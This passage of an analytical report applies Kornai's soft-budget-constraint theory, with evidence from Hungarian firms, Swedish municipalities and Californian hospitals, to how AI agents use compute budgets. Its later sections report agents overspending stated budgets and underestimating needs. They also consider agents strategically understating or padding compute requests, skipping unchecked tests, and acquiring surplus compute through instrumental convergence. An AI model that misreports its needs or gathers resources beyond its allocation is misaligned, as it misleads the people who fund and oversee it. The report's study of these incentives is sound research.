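| Share of overruns covered | Part of the overrun that the unit never repays, divided by the whole overrun | Close to 1 |
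| Time to top-up | Days from the last credit spent to the next credit received | Close to zero |
| Requests relative to later use | Credits first requested, divided by credits eventually used | Repeatedly well below 1 |
| Units actually stopped | Units that cut back or stopped, divided by units that reached their limit | Close to zero |
| Stated expectation of rescue | Units' estimates, before the period starts, of how much of an overrun a funder would cover | Close to 1 |

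To calculate the share covered, let *U* be the compute that a unit used, valued at the full internal price, *G* its original grant, and *R* the amount that it later repaid from its own credits. Then

share covered = (*U* − *G* − *R*) / (*U* − *G*)

If the testing department repaid 22,000 credits out of its next grant, the share would be 89,000 ÷ 111,000, or about 0.8. The result is the same whether the finance office used top-ups, waivers, bad loans or a discount, because the formula uses the amount the unit repaid, whatever the funder called its help. For jobs that jumped the queue, *U* should include the price of immediate service. The formula does not detect a funder who prevents overruns with a generous grant, so the company should also check whether units that overrun get larger grants next time.

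The share covered can be misleading on its own because it leaves out units that the funder refused. Suppose 12 units reach their limits in a quarter. The funder refuses two, which stop. The other ten overrun by a total of 500,000 credits and later repay 50,000, so the share covered is 0.9. If the units were otherwise similar, one that reached its limit had a 10-in-12 chance of help and could expect the funder to cover about 0.75 of an overrun (10/12 × 0.9). A company that refused 11 of the 12 and covered the twelfth unit's overrun in full would have a share covered of 1, even though its budgets were mostly hard.

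The number of stopped units needs a similar check. If no unit stopped last year, the funder may have rescued every unit that reached its limit, or the threat of refusal may have kept any unit from reaching it. The company can distinguish these cases by dividing the number of stopped units by the number that reached their limits, though a company with very hard budgets may have too few such units for a reliable figure. The company should also check that a stopped unit did not continue on another team's credits.

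A short wait for a top-up suggests that approval is routine. At Salesforce, approval took only the press of a button. A long wait sets a unit back even if the funder eventually covers everything. If the testing department stood idle for two weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, it would lose 15 per cent of its working time, so it might prefer to save credits. When the company calculates the typical wait, it must include units that are still waiting or never got an answer. Otherwise, a funder who quickly approves a few requests and ignores the rest will look very generous.

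The ratio of compute requested to compute used can be above or below 1. The testing department asked for 130,000 credits and used 241,000, a ratio of 0.54. A single low ratio may only reflect a bad forecast, but if it happens every quarter, the department may be asking for too little because it expects to get more later, as Hungarian managers did with their investment projects. A ratio well above 1 usually indicates padding. The units that each requested 54 GPUs and used 25 had a ratio of 2.16, although nobody had rescued them. An expanding unit that uses everything it gets may have a ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio will not detect investment hunger.

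Of the measures of softness, a unit's stated expectation of rescue comes closest to Kornai's definition. A company could ask each unit in advance what share of a 20 per cent overrun it expects the finance office to cover. Managers may understate what they expect if the finance office will read their answers, so someone else should collect them. AI agents' answers may not match their behaviour, so the company should also check whether their requests for compute change when it shows them a different record of past rescues.

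Comparing units' expectations with the finance office's record can show whether budgets are likely to soften or harden. Suppose the 12 units had expected the office to cover 0.4 of any overrun on average, when it actually covered 0.75. They would have planned more cautiously than they needed to, and their budgets would probably soften next quarter as news of the ten rescues spread.

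## What happened when firms, hospitals and local governments expected rescue

Researchers who study soft budgets can't tell whether expecting rescue harms organisations just by comparing rescued organisations with others. Rescued organisations often perform worse, but they needed rescue because they were already doing badly, and their accounts don't record what their managers expected.

### How losses disappeared in Hungary

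In the early 1980s, Kornai and Ágnes Matits led a team that fed the annual accounts of every Hungarian state firm into a computer. In *Softness of the Budget Constraint* (1984), they used the accounts for 1975 to 1980 to find out how much a firm's own results affected the profit it kept. They calculated each firm's "original" profit by removing the subsidies it received and adding back the taxes it paid, then compared this with the profit in its official accounts and the profit left after all redistribution. The table gives their results for 1980, when there were 1,636 state firms. Profitability is profit as a percentage of the firm's assets.

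| | Original profit | Profit in the official accounts | Profit after all redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms making a loss | 24% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Number of firms with profitability above 30% | 168 | 68 | 8 |

The state covered the losses of weak firms and took most of the exceptional profits of strong ones. The correlation between original and final profitability was only 0.22, where 1 would mean they moved in step and 0 that they had no such relationship. It was 0.01 in industry and 0.73 in state agriculture. Kornai and Matits thought the figure for agriculture might be higher because state farms had adapted to the profit-seeking cooperatives and private plots around them.

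Profit also had little to do with which firms survived. More than a fifth of firms had persistent original losses, but only 6.5 per cent closed or merged with another firm over five years. Those that did were often the more profitable ones. In light industry, the firms that closed or merged after 1978 had an average original profitability of 21.5 per cent in 1978, compared with 8.8 per cent for the long-term survivors. The authorities chose to close or merge these firms, and none went bankrupt in the usual sense. Profit had little bearing on which firms could expand either. The correlation between a firm's original profitability in 1975 and its investment in 1976 was −0.03.

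These figures depend on prices that the state often controlled. A well-run firm could make an original loss because it had to sell too cheaply, and Kornai and Matits did not claim that original profit measured efficiency. Their calculation also did not remove the effect of earlier taxes and subsidies on the prices of a firm's supplies. But the study covers every state firm and shows that managers had good reason to expect rescue, though not how much better they would have run their firms without that expectation.

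### Whether firms cut costs when rescue becomes less likely

If a firm expects to bear its own losses, it should respond to them by cutting waste. Li and Liang (1998) tested this on Chinese state firms in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*. They found that employing people outside production, investing in projects with below-average returns, and paying excessive bonuses all contributed significantly to losses. They found no evidence that firms reduced any of the three after losing money.

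Djankov and Murrell (2002) report in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition* that, in a sample of 681 firms from 1980 to 1994, removing all the non-production workers would have avoided 38 per cent of the losses. Excess bonuses accounted for 39 per cent of the losses. Without the inefficient investments, the average firm's profit margin would have been 2.3 per cent instead of −8.7 per cent.

The figure for labour is probably too high, because it assumes that non-production workers contributed nothing. These workers included political counsellors, but also cleaners, some of whom a factory needs. The failure to cut staff also doesn't prove that managers were counting on rescue, since officials may have stopped them from dismissing anyone. Li and Liang concluded that political influence, lenders' problems with information and commitment, and control by insiders all played a part.

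After communist rule ended in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, some firms lost government support much sooner than others, which gave researchers more to compare. Djankov and Murrell combined 31 analyses from 11 studies of these firms and found that firms with harder budgets restructured more, as measured by sales growth or productivity. The combined test statistic was 8.4, and anything above about 2 is hard to attribute to chance. It fell to 6.8 when they gave more weight to analyses that dealt better with the possibility that poor performance had caused the rescues. For the former Soviet republics alone, the same adjustment reduced it from 4.2 to 2.3, so the evidence there is much weaker.

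The relationship was also weak. After allowing for other differences between firms, the correlation between hard budgets and restructuring was about 0.03 in Eastern Europe and 0.07 in the former Soviet republics, so hardness accounted for less than half of one per cent of the remaining variation in either region. Some individual studies nevertheless found large effects. One estimated that soft budgets lowered Bulgarian firms' annual growth by 3 percentage points. Both results can be right if soft budgets seriously harm a small number of firms. Poor measures of softness would also make the correlation look weaker than it is.

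The studies often measured soft budgets poorly. Five of them, including a survey of some 3,300 firms in 25 countries by Wendy Carlin and co-authors, treated current government support as a sign of a soft budget. But a profitable firm may receive a subsidy because the government holds down the price of its product, and a firm that confidently expects rescue may not have needed it yet. In the early 1990s, support came mainly through unpaid taxes and social security contributions in Poland and through bank loans in Romania, so a study that counted only subsidies would have missed most of it.

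Djankov and Murrell accept that none of the studies in their synthesis fully resolved reverse causation. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues later pointed out that the synthesis had combined different performance indicators into a single measure. It therefore provides better evidence that hard budgets improve performance than of the size of the improvement.

Djankov and Murrell consider a survey in Mongolia the closest to what the theory requires. In it, the managers of 249 privatised firms imagined a sudden fall in revenue that might force them to lay off workers. They then rated the help they expected from the government from 0 (none) to 10 (enough to replace all the lost revenue). That rating divided by ten is close to what we have called *s*.

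Most firms had hard budgets. In the survey, 73 per cent of managers expected no help with lost revenue, and only 2.4 per cent expected all of it to be covered. But in firms that central government still mostly owned, almost half of managers expected some help, and 31 per cent expected at least half of the lost revenue to be covered. By the survey's estimate, privatisation had reduced the share of firms with soft budgets from 78 to 23 per cent. The true effect may be smaller if the government had kept the firms it already intended to protect.

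Hard budgets seem better at making firms cut costs than at making them find new ways to earn money. In *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, Coricelli and Djankov studied more than 4,000 Romanian firms from 1992 to 1995. Firms with harder budgets shed more labour, but more active restructuring required outside finance. Research on Czech, Hungarian and Polish firms similarly found that harder budgets improved cost efficiency without raising revenue.

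An AI unit could face the same difficulty. If the finance office refuses to top up the testing department's budget, the agents can drop some tests the same day. Rewriting the tests to run faster might save more, but the rewrite may need compute that the department can no longer afford. The company may then have to pay for the rewrite separately.

Extra money for restructuring may achieve little while rescues continue. From 1992 to 1994, Romania offered twelve months' wages to employees who left large loss-making firms. According to Djankov and Murrell, the scheme failed because the government also kept lending to the firms, so they had no reason to shrink.

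### Swedish municipalities and their neighbours' rescues

Sweden's central government made 1,408 discretionary transfers to local governments between 1979 and 1992. *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2010) used these transfers to estimate how expecting help affects a municipality's debt. Going from a hard to a soft budget constraint raised debt by more than 20 per cent on average.

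Simply comparing the debts of municipalities that did and did not receive transfers would have been misleading, because heavily indebted municipalities were more likely to need one. An earlier paper, Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg (2003), in *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints*, explains how to get around this. It assumes that municipalities form their expectations rationally from what they have seen. The method has two steps:

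1. Estimate each municipality's chance of being rescued from its own past rescues and those of other municipalities.
2. Test whether municipalities with a higher estimated chance have more debt.

Suppose two similar municipalities each have an estimated 10 per cent chance of rescue. The government then rescues several neighbours of the first, and the first municipality's estimated chance rises to 40 per cent. If it then starts to borrow more than the second, it is probably because it now expects help.

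This reasoning works only if past rescues affect borrowing solely by changing expectations. A municipality's own past rescue may not meet that condition, because it also brought in money, and whatever caused the original trouble may have continued. A neighbour's rescue brings the municipality no money, so it is better evidence of the effect of expectations. But neighbours often share an economy, so a local recession could cause both one municipality's rescue and another's borrowing.

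The earlier paper covered 286 municipalities and 1,697 rescues between 1974 and 1992. When expectations were estimated from a municipality's own past rescues, going from no chance of rescue to certainty raised its debt by 6 to 10 per cent. The effect of neighbours' rescues was about four times as large. Some of this difference may reflect local recessions, but if much of it comes from municipalities learning from their neighbours' rescues, a funder that looks only at the unit it rescued will greatly underestimate the cost of the rescue. A company that gives extra compute to one AI unit should also check whether other units with access to the record begin asking for more.

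The terms of a rescue seem to matter too. Dietrichson and Ellegård (2015), in *Assist or desist?*, studied 36 financially troubled Swedish municipalities that received grants on condition that they first cut their costs and balanced their budgets. For each one, they looked for similar municipalities that could suggest what would have happened without the grant. They concluded that the grants had not weakened financial discipline and might have improved it. Because the cuts had to come first, the grants rewarded municipalities for doing what a hard budget would have forced them to do.

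### Californian hospitals that could not keep a windfall

Kornai and Matits thought that a firm's budget constraint softens both when the state covers its losses and when the state takes its profits, because either way the firm's results matter less to the firm. A change in hospital funding in California was an unusually good test of what happens when an owner takes the gains.

In 1990 the state began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. A hospital qualified if at least 25 per cent of its costs came from treating uninsured patients and patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It then received between $240 and $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients.

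Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, compared how 397 hospitals responded between 1987 and 1995 to a scheme that made Medicaid patients profitable to treat. Private hospitals competed for these patients, and the share treated in public hospitals fell from 42 to 29 per cent in five years. The scheme hardly changed the incentive to treat uninsured patients, and public hospitals' share of them rose from 38 to 48 per cent. For-profit and charitable private hospitals behaved in much the same way, while public hospitals did not respond to the scheme.

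Duggan's explanation is that the public hospitals had nothing to gain. For every $100 a public hospital received from the scheme, local government cut its subsidy by about $100. An AI unit would be in the same position if it earned 10,000 credits by working for another department and the finance office then cut its next grant by 10,000. It would have little reason to look for such work, even if the office never covered an overrun.

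Restrictions on managers' pay are a less convincing explanation, because charitable hospitals also cannot distribute profits to the people who run them, yet they responded as strongly as for-profit hospitals did.

But the private hospitals mostly saved the money instead of using it as the government had hoped. For every $100 they received, net worth rose by $85 at charitable hospitals and by $100 at for-profit ones, mostly in financial assets. Duggan found no increase in spending on care and no sign that infant mortality improved more in areas where many Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals. Letting a unit keep what it earns gives it a reason to earn more, but it may then hoard the proceeds. If a company rewards AI agents for unspent credits, it should also check that they still do the work.

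The study is limited as evidence about soft budgets because Duggan observed owners taking gains, not covering overruns. Duggan acknowledges that the term usually refers to bailouts. Counties with their own hospitals for the poor also had to contribute to the fund that paid for the scheme, so they may have made some of their subsidy cuts to recover that contribution.

Later research on American hospitals paid more attention to expected rescue. In *The Effect of Soft Budget Constraints on Access and Quality*, Shen and Eggleston argue that a hospital's past and current profits give an incomplete picture of its incentives. A hospital that is losing money may feel secure because a sponsor would bail it out, while a more profitable one may have no such sponsor.

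Hard cost control can also damage care. In *Soft Budget Constraints and Ownership* (2011), Eggleston and Shen found that for-profit hospitals had higher death rates than other hospitals with similar budget constraints, and were more likely to drop services that poor patients relied on. The study compared types of owner, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a given hospital's budget became harder. But it suggests that organisations under pressure to save will cut whatever nobody is checking. The testing department could meet a hard budget by skipping tests for rare faults, and the company might not find out until a customer encountered one of those faults.

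### Support within a group of companies

Business groups are made up of legally separate firms with common owners. Support between parts of a company is easiest to see in these groups because it often takes the form of loans between members. In a 2007 study of Indian business groups, Gopalan, Nanda and Seru found that these loans usually went to financially weaker members. One likely reason was to protect the rest of the group, since after a group's first bankruptcy its other members raised less outside finance and invested less.

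Such loans can be a useful way to share risk. Suppose two AI units each receive 100 credits a quarter, and each needs either 80 or 120, depending on how much work arrives. If the unit with a quiet quarter gives its spare 20 credits to the busy one, both can finish their work. Over several years neither unit takes more from the other than it gives, although in any single quarter the transfer looks like a rescue.

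The pattern of support over time is more revealing. If a unit sometimes gives support and sometimes receives it, the transfers probably reflect luck. If the same unit receives support every quarter, either its grant is too small or it has learned that it can overspend. More than a fifth of Hungarian state firms would have made persistent losses without support, which is hard to explain as risk sharing. The Romanian researchers found that firms with negative cash flow throughout 1991 to 1994 received about 50 per cent more bank credit relative to their revenue than firms that recovered, and shed less labour.

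Units can become careless even when they support each other equally. If each of the two AI units expects the other to cover its next 20 credits, both may stop trying to save compute. A company would therefore need to know how the units behave when they can't share, as well as which one covered the other. The Indian loans show that groups support their weaker members, but they alone don't show that this support made the members less careful.

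### How much more the rescued organisations wanted

There is fairly good evidence that organisations with soft budgets put off restructuring and keep more staff than they need. The Swedish research provides good evidence that they also borrow more. There is much less evidence for Kornai's stronger claim that they have investment hunger.

In Sweden, moving from a hard to a soft budget constraint raised municipal debt by about a fifth, which is substantial but far from unlimited demand. Lenders or voters may have stopped municipalities from borrowing as much as they wanted, in which case their debt would understate their investment hunger. Municipalities may also have run out of projects they wanted.

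In 1952 Sweden merged many small municipalities, and each new municipality took over its members' debts. If *n* equal municipalities merged, each could expect to bear only 1/*n* of what it had borrowed beforehand, so its softness was 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.5 with two members and 0.9 with ten. The perceived-price calculation therefore predicts that municipalities joining larger mergers would borrow more. In *Merged Municipalities, Higher Debt*, Jordahl and Liang (2006) found that municipalities did increase their debt before merging, but that the increase was no greater where more municipalities would share it. People may respond to knowing that others will pay without working out how much.

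The studies of firms do not settle the matter either. Hungarian firms invested regardless of their profits, which could mean that they had investment hunger or that ministries chose which projects to build. The low-return projects in China show that firms invested badly, but a firm can invest badly without wanting to invest forever.

Accounts are a poor source for this question because they record what an organisation spent, not what it requested and was refused. A better test would track how requests change after they are granted. Suppose two similar units each ask for 200 GPU-hours a week and receive 100. If the company then gives one of them all 200 and it keeps asking for 200, its demand had a limit. If it asks for 300, then for 400 after receiving 300, and its workload has not grown, it may have investment hunger. Ministries seldom had the spare resources to try this, but a company with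 a compute pool can do it easily using its scheduler's records.

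## How AI agents behave under stated, enforced and priced budgets

A company can tell an AI agent its budget, stop the agent when the budget runs out, or charge the agent for what it uses. Researchers tested all three in 2026, mostly on agents that write code. Stopping an agent limited its spending, but stating a budget or raising a charge often had little effect.

### Stating a budget and enforcing it

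Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the effect of a limit from the effect of knowing about it. They gave an AI model short Python programs, each containing a bug, and up to ten turns to fix each one. On each turn the model submitted a complete corrected program and was told only how many hidden tests it passed. In the main experiment, the model attempted each of 136 programs four times under each of five conditions. Calibration and follow-up experiments brought the total to 5,835 runs.

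In three of the conditions, a cap stopped each run at 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. Some prompts also contained a sentence stating that budget. Others contained a placebo sentence of similar length, which described the task only as one of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Bugs fixed | Tokens per run | Tokens per bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no extra sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
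| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, no extra sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

When the prompt stated a budget that nobody enforced, the model used about six times the stated number of tokens, only 8 per cent fewer than it used with no budget. An enforced cap cut spending by about 94 per cent and lowered the share of bugs fixed by 20 percentage points.

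Without a cap or a budget sentence, about 144 of the 544 runs failed, and 136 runs reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. If those 136 runs used close to 40,000 tokens each, they account for nearly all the tokens used, and most of the successful runs used few. The cap therefore saved compute mainly by ending runs that would have failed, though it also ended some that would have succeeded on a later attempt. On a separate set of 18 programs, the model fixed 63 per cent of the bugs when the cap allowed one attempt, 71 per cent with two and 82 per cent with four.

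Under the cap, stating the budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with adding no sentence. The placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points, so the gain from stating the budget isn't evidence that agents work better when they know their limits. Compared with the placebo, the budget sentence lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did not help either. Nabi and colleagues suspect that any extra sentence shifts a model's output a little, but they tried only one placebo, and its mention of evaluations might have affected the result.

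The model that used six times its stated budget saw no record of earlier runs, so unlike a Hungarian manager who expects the ministry to pay, it had no particular reason to expect a rescue. It also had few ways to save. The software kept asking for another program until one passed or the turns ran out, and the model could end a run early only by repeatedly replying without any code. The testing department's agents choose how many tests to run, so they could respond to a stated budget in many more ways.

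The results may not carry over to stronger agents. The main model was an open model with 30 billion parameters, run in compressed form on ordinary processors. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a frontier model on larger software projects but had no budget for the cloud computing.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a much larger budget, 5 million tokens, to turn their own abilities into cheap artifacts that can run at scale. Many agents used it up. When the researchers reran those cases without the limit, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short for other reasons. The agents presumably had not expected this rescue, so the reruns show what an agent that has run out can gain from more compute, but not whether it would have worked differently if it had expected the extra tokens.

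### How well agents forecast their needs

An agent can only plan within a budget if it has some idea of how much compute its work will use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many as another on the same problem.

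Success rates rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off as token use increased. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of them could solve. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on these problems, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra.

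*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that specifying some tasks more carefully substantially reduces the number of tokens an agent uses, and that a cheap probe can help predict the cost of a new task.

Random variation can push a single task over its budget, but it explains little of an overrun as large as the testing department's, which was about 85 per cent. If the cost of one run typically differs from the average by 50 per cent, the average cost of 100 independent runs would typically be within about 5 per cent of what the department expected.

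All eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues underestimated the tokens they would need, and a consistent error like this does not average out. The correlation between a model's predictions and its actual use never exceeded 0.39. Two of the older models also spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a task as on doing it.

Lin and colleagues found that agents are still too optimistic while they work. They let agents finish their runs, then replayed each one and asked the agent at every turn how much more it would need. The agent could give a range or say that the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, agents underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, agents still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Their judgement changed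 sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings would be useful. Had the software stopped each run when the agent first called the task impossible, it would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because agents sometimes called a task impossible and then finished it.

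The value of a finished task determines whether that is a good exchange. Suppose 40 out of 100 runs fail and each failed run uses 50 credits, for a total of 2,000. A rule that halves this total but loses three successes saves 1,000 credits, or about 330 for each success lost. If a finished task is worth more than that, the company should let the runs continue.

These findings also bear on the commitment problem, because Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the unit knows whether its training run is good or poor. A unit that believes all its runs are good will submit all of them, whatever it thinks the funder will do. In the earlier example, if the funder refused the second tranche, it would then lose 0.3 on each poor run without deterring any submissions. The funder would do better to improve the unit's forecasts first.

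Training can improve some of a model's forecasts about its budget. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether a puzzle was still solvable within its budget, and its accuracy rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. The model had more trouble estimating how much more it would need to finish, and even after further training, only 47 per cent of its ranges contained the true amount. Models that learned to forecast on one kind of task also did much worse on another.

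### What rewards teach agents about overspending

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can make agents respect a budget. It used two small open models, mainly on a benchmark where agents write code to complete requests in simulated apps. The budget limited tokens, turns or calls to the apps, and on every turn the software stated how much remained.

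Some agents earned a reward for completing the task even if they exceeded their budget. Others received the same budget information but lost reward if they went over budget. Under the simplest such rule, an agent that completed the task over budget earned nothing.

The agents rewarded only for success often exceeded their budgets and spent similar amounts whether the stated budget was large or small. The agents that lost reward for overspending generally adapted to the budget. For example, several of them made nearly two app calls per turn with a budget of ten turns, and about 1.5 with a budget of 32. The agents rewarded only for success made about one call per turn with either budget. The better penalties also worked for budgets not seen in training and on a different set of tasks.

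Under a harsher penalty, which gave any overrun a score of −1 even if the agent completed the task, agents generally kept to their budgets most reliably. But their rate of success within the budget was on average 6 points below that of the best method, compared with 3.3 points below for the simple rule. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty may make an agent hesitate near the limit.

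Letting agents overrun during training also helped. Agents whose training runs stopped at the limit ended up 7.6 points below the best method. Under the simple rule, runs continued past the limit without earning anything, so the agents could learn from what they did after the budget ran out.

An agent rewarded only for success during training keeps its full reward however far it exceeds its budget. This is like having every overrun covered, so the budget has a softness of 1. Under the simple penalty, an agent that overruns loses its entire reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents ignore stated budgets when their training has not penalized overruns.

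It gives less support to the idea of investment hunger. The agents never asked for more compute, and those rewarded only for success did not spend more when the stated budget was larger. They appear to have used what they thought the task needed and largely ignored the limit.

### Whether agents respond to a price

Several researchers have given agents a budget to spend on individual actions. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, for example, agents in a programming contest spend credits on every prompt, compilation and test. Testing whether prices restrain demand, however, requires changing the price while keeping everything else the same.

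Wang and Xu (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in *ALLOCBENCH*. The model saw a sequence of 60 mathematical problems of eight types, three of which appeared often. It could buy a limited number of tools, each of which would solve the current problem and every later one of the same type, for one point per problem. A sensible buyer waits to see which types recur. The model had to write code for each tool it bought, except in an abstract version of the game, where it collected coloured balls.

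Wang and Xu raised the charge for a tool from 0 to 24 points. At 24, a tool almost never earns back the charge. The table gives the results when Haiku could buy up to three tools. "Bought at first sight" is the share of times Haiku bought a tool when it first saw a type. The best possible score assumes perfect knowledge of the sequence.

| Charge per tool | Balls: bought at first sight | Balls: net points | Code: bought at first sight | Code: net points | Best possible |
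|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7% | 37.5 | 97.3% | 32.7 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 10.1 | 100% | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| 24 | 5.7% | −33.4 | 98.6% | −38.5 | 0.1 |

When Haiku had to write code, it bought tools immediately at every price. In the ball game, it waited longer when the charge rose. Wang and Xu conclude that Haiku responds to prices in the abstract but not when it builds things.

The scores suggest that even the abstract response was weak. When Haiku could buy only one item, it bought one in every sequence at all three charges, in both versions of the game. With three available, it lost 33 points per sequence at the highest charge, though buying nothing would have avoided any loss. If it bought all three, the charges came to 72 points and it earned about 39 before them, close to what it earned when everything was free. So the higher charge made Haiku wait longer but probably did little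 to reduce how much it bought.

Haiku had a hard budget, since nobody would cover a negative score, but it behaved much like a unit that perceives a price near zero, (1 − *s*)*p* with *s* close to 1. If a company raises its internal price and its agents don't respond, the company can't tell from this alone whether they expect a rescue or aren't considering the price.

The price test covered only one fairly small model, but Wang and Xu also compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with free tools. All four were impatient when they had to build and run real tools, each making between 88 and 100 per cent of its purchases at first sight, compared with at most 28 per cent in the ball game. Wang and Xu suspect that training on coding problems unrelated to one another teaches models to concentrate on the current problem. They suggest letting one agent decide what to build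 and another build it, though they did not test this.

### When the agent bears the cost itself

Agents can respond to costs much more precisely when the choice is simple. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game from Bengt Holmström's theory of teams. According to the theory, people put in too little effort if they bear its whole cost but receive only part of the benefit. In the game, an agent can either answer its own question and earn 0.35, or pay a cost *k* to discover a hazard that threatens its partner. Discovering the hazard earns the team a reward.

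In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script, and the agent receives α from the team reward, where α is its share. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore help if

α − *k* > 0.35

For instance, if helping costs 0.10, the agent should start helping when its share exceeds 0.45. Malenfant varied the share and tried nine values of *k*, which gave 3,015 decisions per model.

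Three of the five models that Malenfant tested this way switched close to the predicted point. GPT-5.6 Sol missed it by an average of 0.013. The model never helped when helping would have lost it 0.05, and always helped when it would have gained 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra missed by an average of 0.024 and Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.030.

The other two models, Fable 5 and Opus, often helped even when doing so reduced their own payoff. Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of these decisions and Opus in 46 per cent, although Opus switched near the predicted point. Both models answered all of Malenfant's questions about the payoffs correctly. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the partner.

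An AI agent that cares about the rest of the company might leave GPUs for others even if the finance office would pay for them. It might also overrun its budget for a project it considers important, much as Kornai's managers believed in their own work.

Malenfant's agents faced a single decision with its payoffs spelled out, whereas Haiku had to plan over 60 problems while writing code. This may explain why some models followed the theory closely in Malenfant's experiment and Haiku largely ignored the price in the other, though the models also differed. An AI unit might therefore respond to prices when choosing from a short list of compute requests with the price of each shown, but ignore the same prices in the middle of a task. Malenfant's game charged for information, so someone would still have to test this with compute.

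### Poor forecasting or strategy

The testing department asked for 130,000 credits and used 241,000. Kornai's managers deliberately produced the same pattern by understating a project's cost to get it approved. The forecasting experiments suggest a simpler explanation for an AI unit, which is that its agents tend to underestimate how much compute they will use. Agents in those experiments gave low estimates even though they had nothing to gain from them, since nobody granted or refused compute on that basis.

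AI units usually underestimate how much compute they will need, which can explain requests that are too small but not requests that are too large. If a unit regularly asks for twice what it uses, self-protection or a deliberate attempt to get more is a more likely explanation.

A company could separate these possibilities by having someone with no influence over the budget ask the agent how many credits it expects to use. The company could then compare the answer with the agent's request and test whether the request changes when the agent reads a record of generous top-ups. The figures below are hypothetical and assume the work needs 241,000 credits.

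| Explanation | Private estimate | Request | Likely effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor forecasting | 130,000 | 130,000 | None |
| Asking low to win approval | 240,000 | 130,000 | The agent keeps asking low |
| Padding against expected cuts | 240,000 | 400,000 | The agent pads less |

This comparison can miss strategic underestimates that arise through selection. Suppose the company tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the ones whose projects most often win approval. Versions that underestimate how much compute their projects need will do well, because their requests are smaller. The surviving agents may believe their estimates, so their private answers will match their requests. They will still get the advantage that a Hungarian manager got from an estimate he knew was too low.

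Better information about past costs should correct an honest underestimate. But if the company keeps selecting agents whose low estimates win approval, the underestimates will continue until it also judges agents by the accuracy of their estimates.

### Where investment hunger could come from

Unlike Kornai's managers, an AI agent gains no status or salary from running a larger unit. It could still develop a similar appetite for compute in at least three ways.

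The best-supported possibility is that its objective counts output and ignores spending. The agents that Lamb and colleagues rewarded only for success overspent for this reason. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, provide a model of how such an objective affects demand. In their model, the quality of an agent's work rises with the number of tokens *x* but gains less from each additional one:

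*q* = *M*(1 − e<sup>−*kx*</sup>)

Here *M* is the best quality the agent can approach, and *k* determines how quickly it gets there. The agent receives a share α of the value of its output and pays *c* per token. If the reward is large enough to make any spending worthwhile, its best choice is

*x* = (1/*k*) ln(α*Mk*/*c*)

Now suppose a funder covers a share *s* of the token cost, so that *c* becomes (1 − *s*)*c*. Take *k* = 0.001, and let the first token be worth ten times its price. With no subsidy, the agent uses about 2,300 tokens and reaches 90 per cent of the best quality. If the funder covers 90 per cent of the cost, the agent uses about 4,600 tokens and reaches 99 per cent. If the funder covers 99 per cent, it uses about 6,900 tokens and reaches 99.9 per cent. If tokens are free to the agent, or their cost is left out of its reward, it always gains by using more, because each extra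 token improves quality slightly.

This resembles Kornai's insatiable demand, but the resemblance depends on the shape of the curve. Bai and colleagues found that success stopped rising with cost, and an agent that has fixed a bug has nothing more to do. Open-ended work, such as improving a model that can always get slightly better, fits the formula more closely. Sreenivas and Larson tested their theory with simple learning algorithms, so they did not show that a language model would choose these amounts.

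An AI unit could also learn from past rescues. Lamb and colleagues come closest to testing this. In their experiment, agents that were never penalized for overruns in training went on to overrun, but they may have either learned that someone would cover the excess or never learned that spending matters. We have no comparable evidence about agents that read a log of earlier top-ups. Some of Malenfant's models weighed their payoffs accurately enough to exploit such a log, while Haiku's response to prices suggests that other agents might read it without changing their behavior.

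A more general argument is that compute helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent will want more of it whatever it is trying to do. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. The budget experiments are a weak test of this argument, because they gave agents a fixed task and no way to acquire compute for later use. An agent that values compute for future tasks should avoid wasting it and try to build up a reserve, but agents in these experiments often used a lot of compute on work that was making no progress. An AI unit that requested far more than its task needed and kept the surplus would be better evidence for instrumental convergence.

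### The missing experiment

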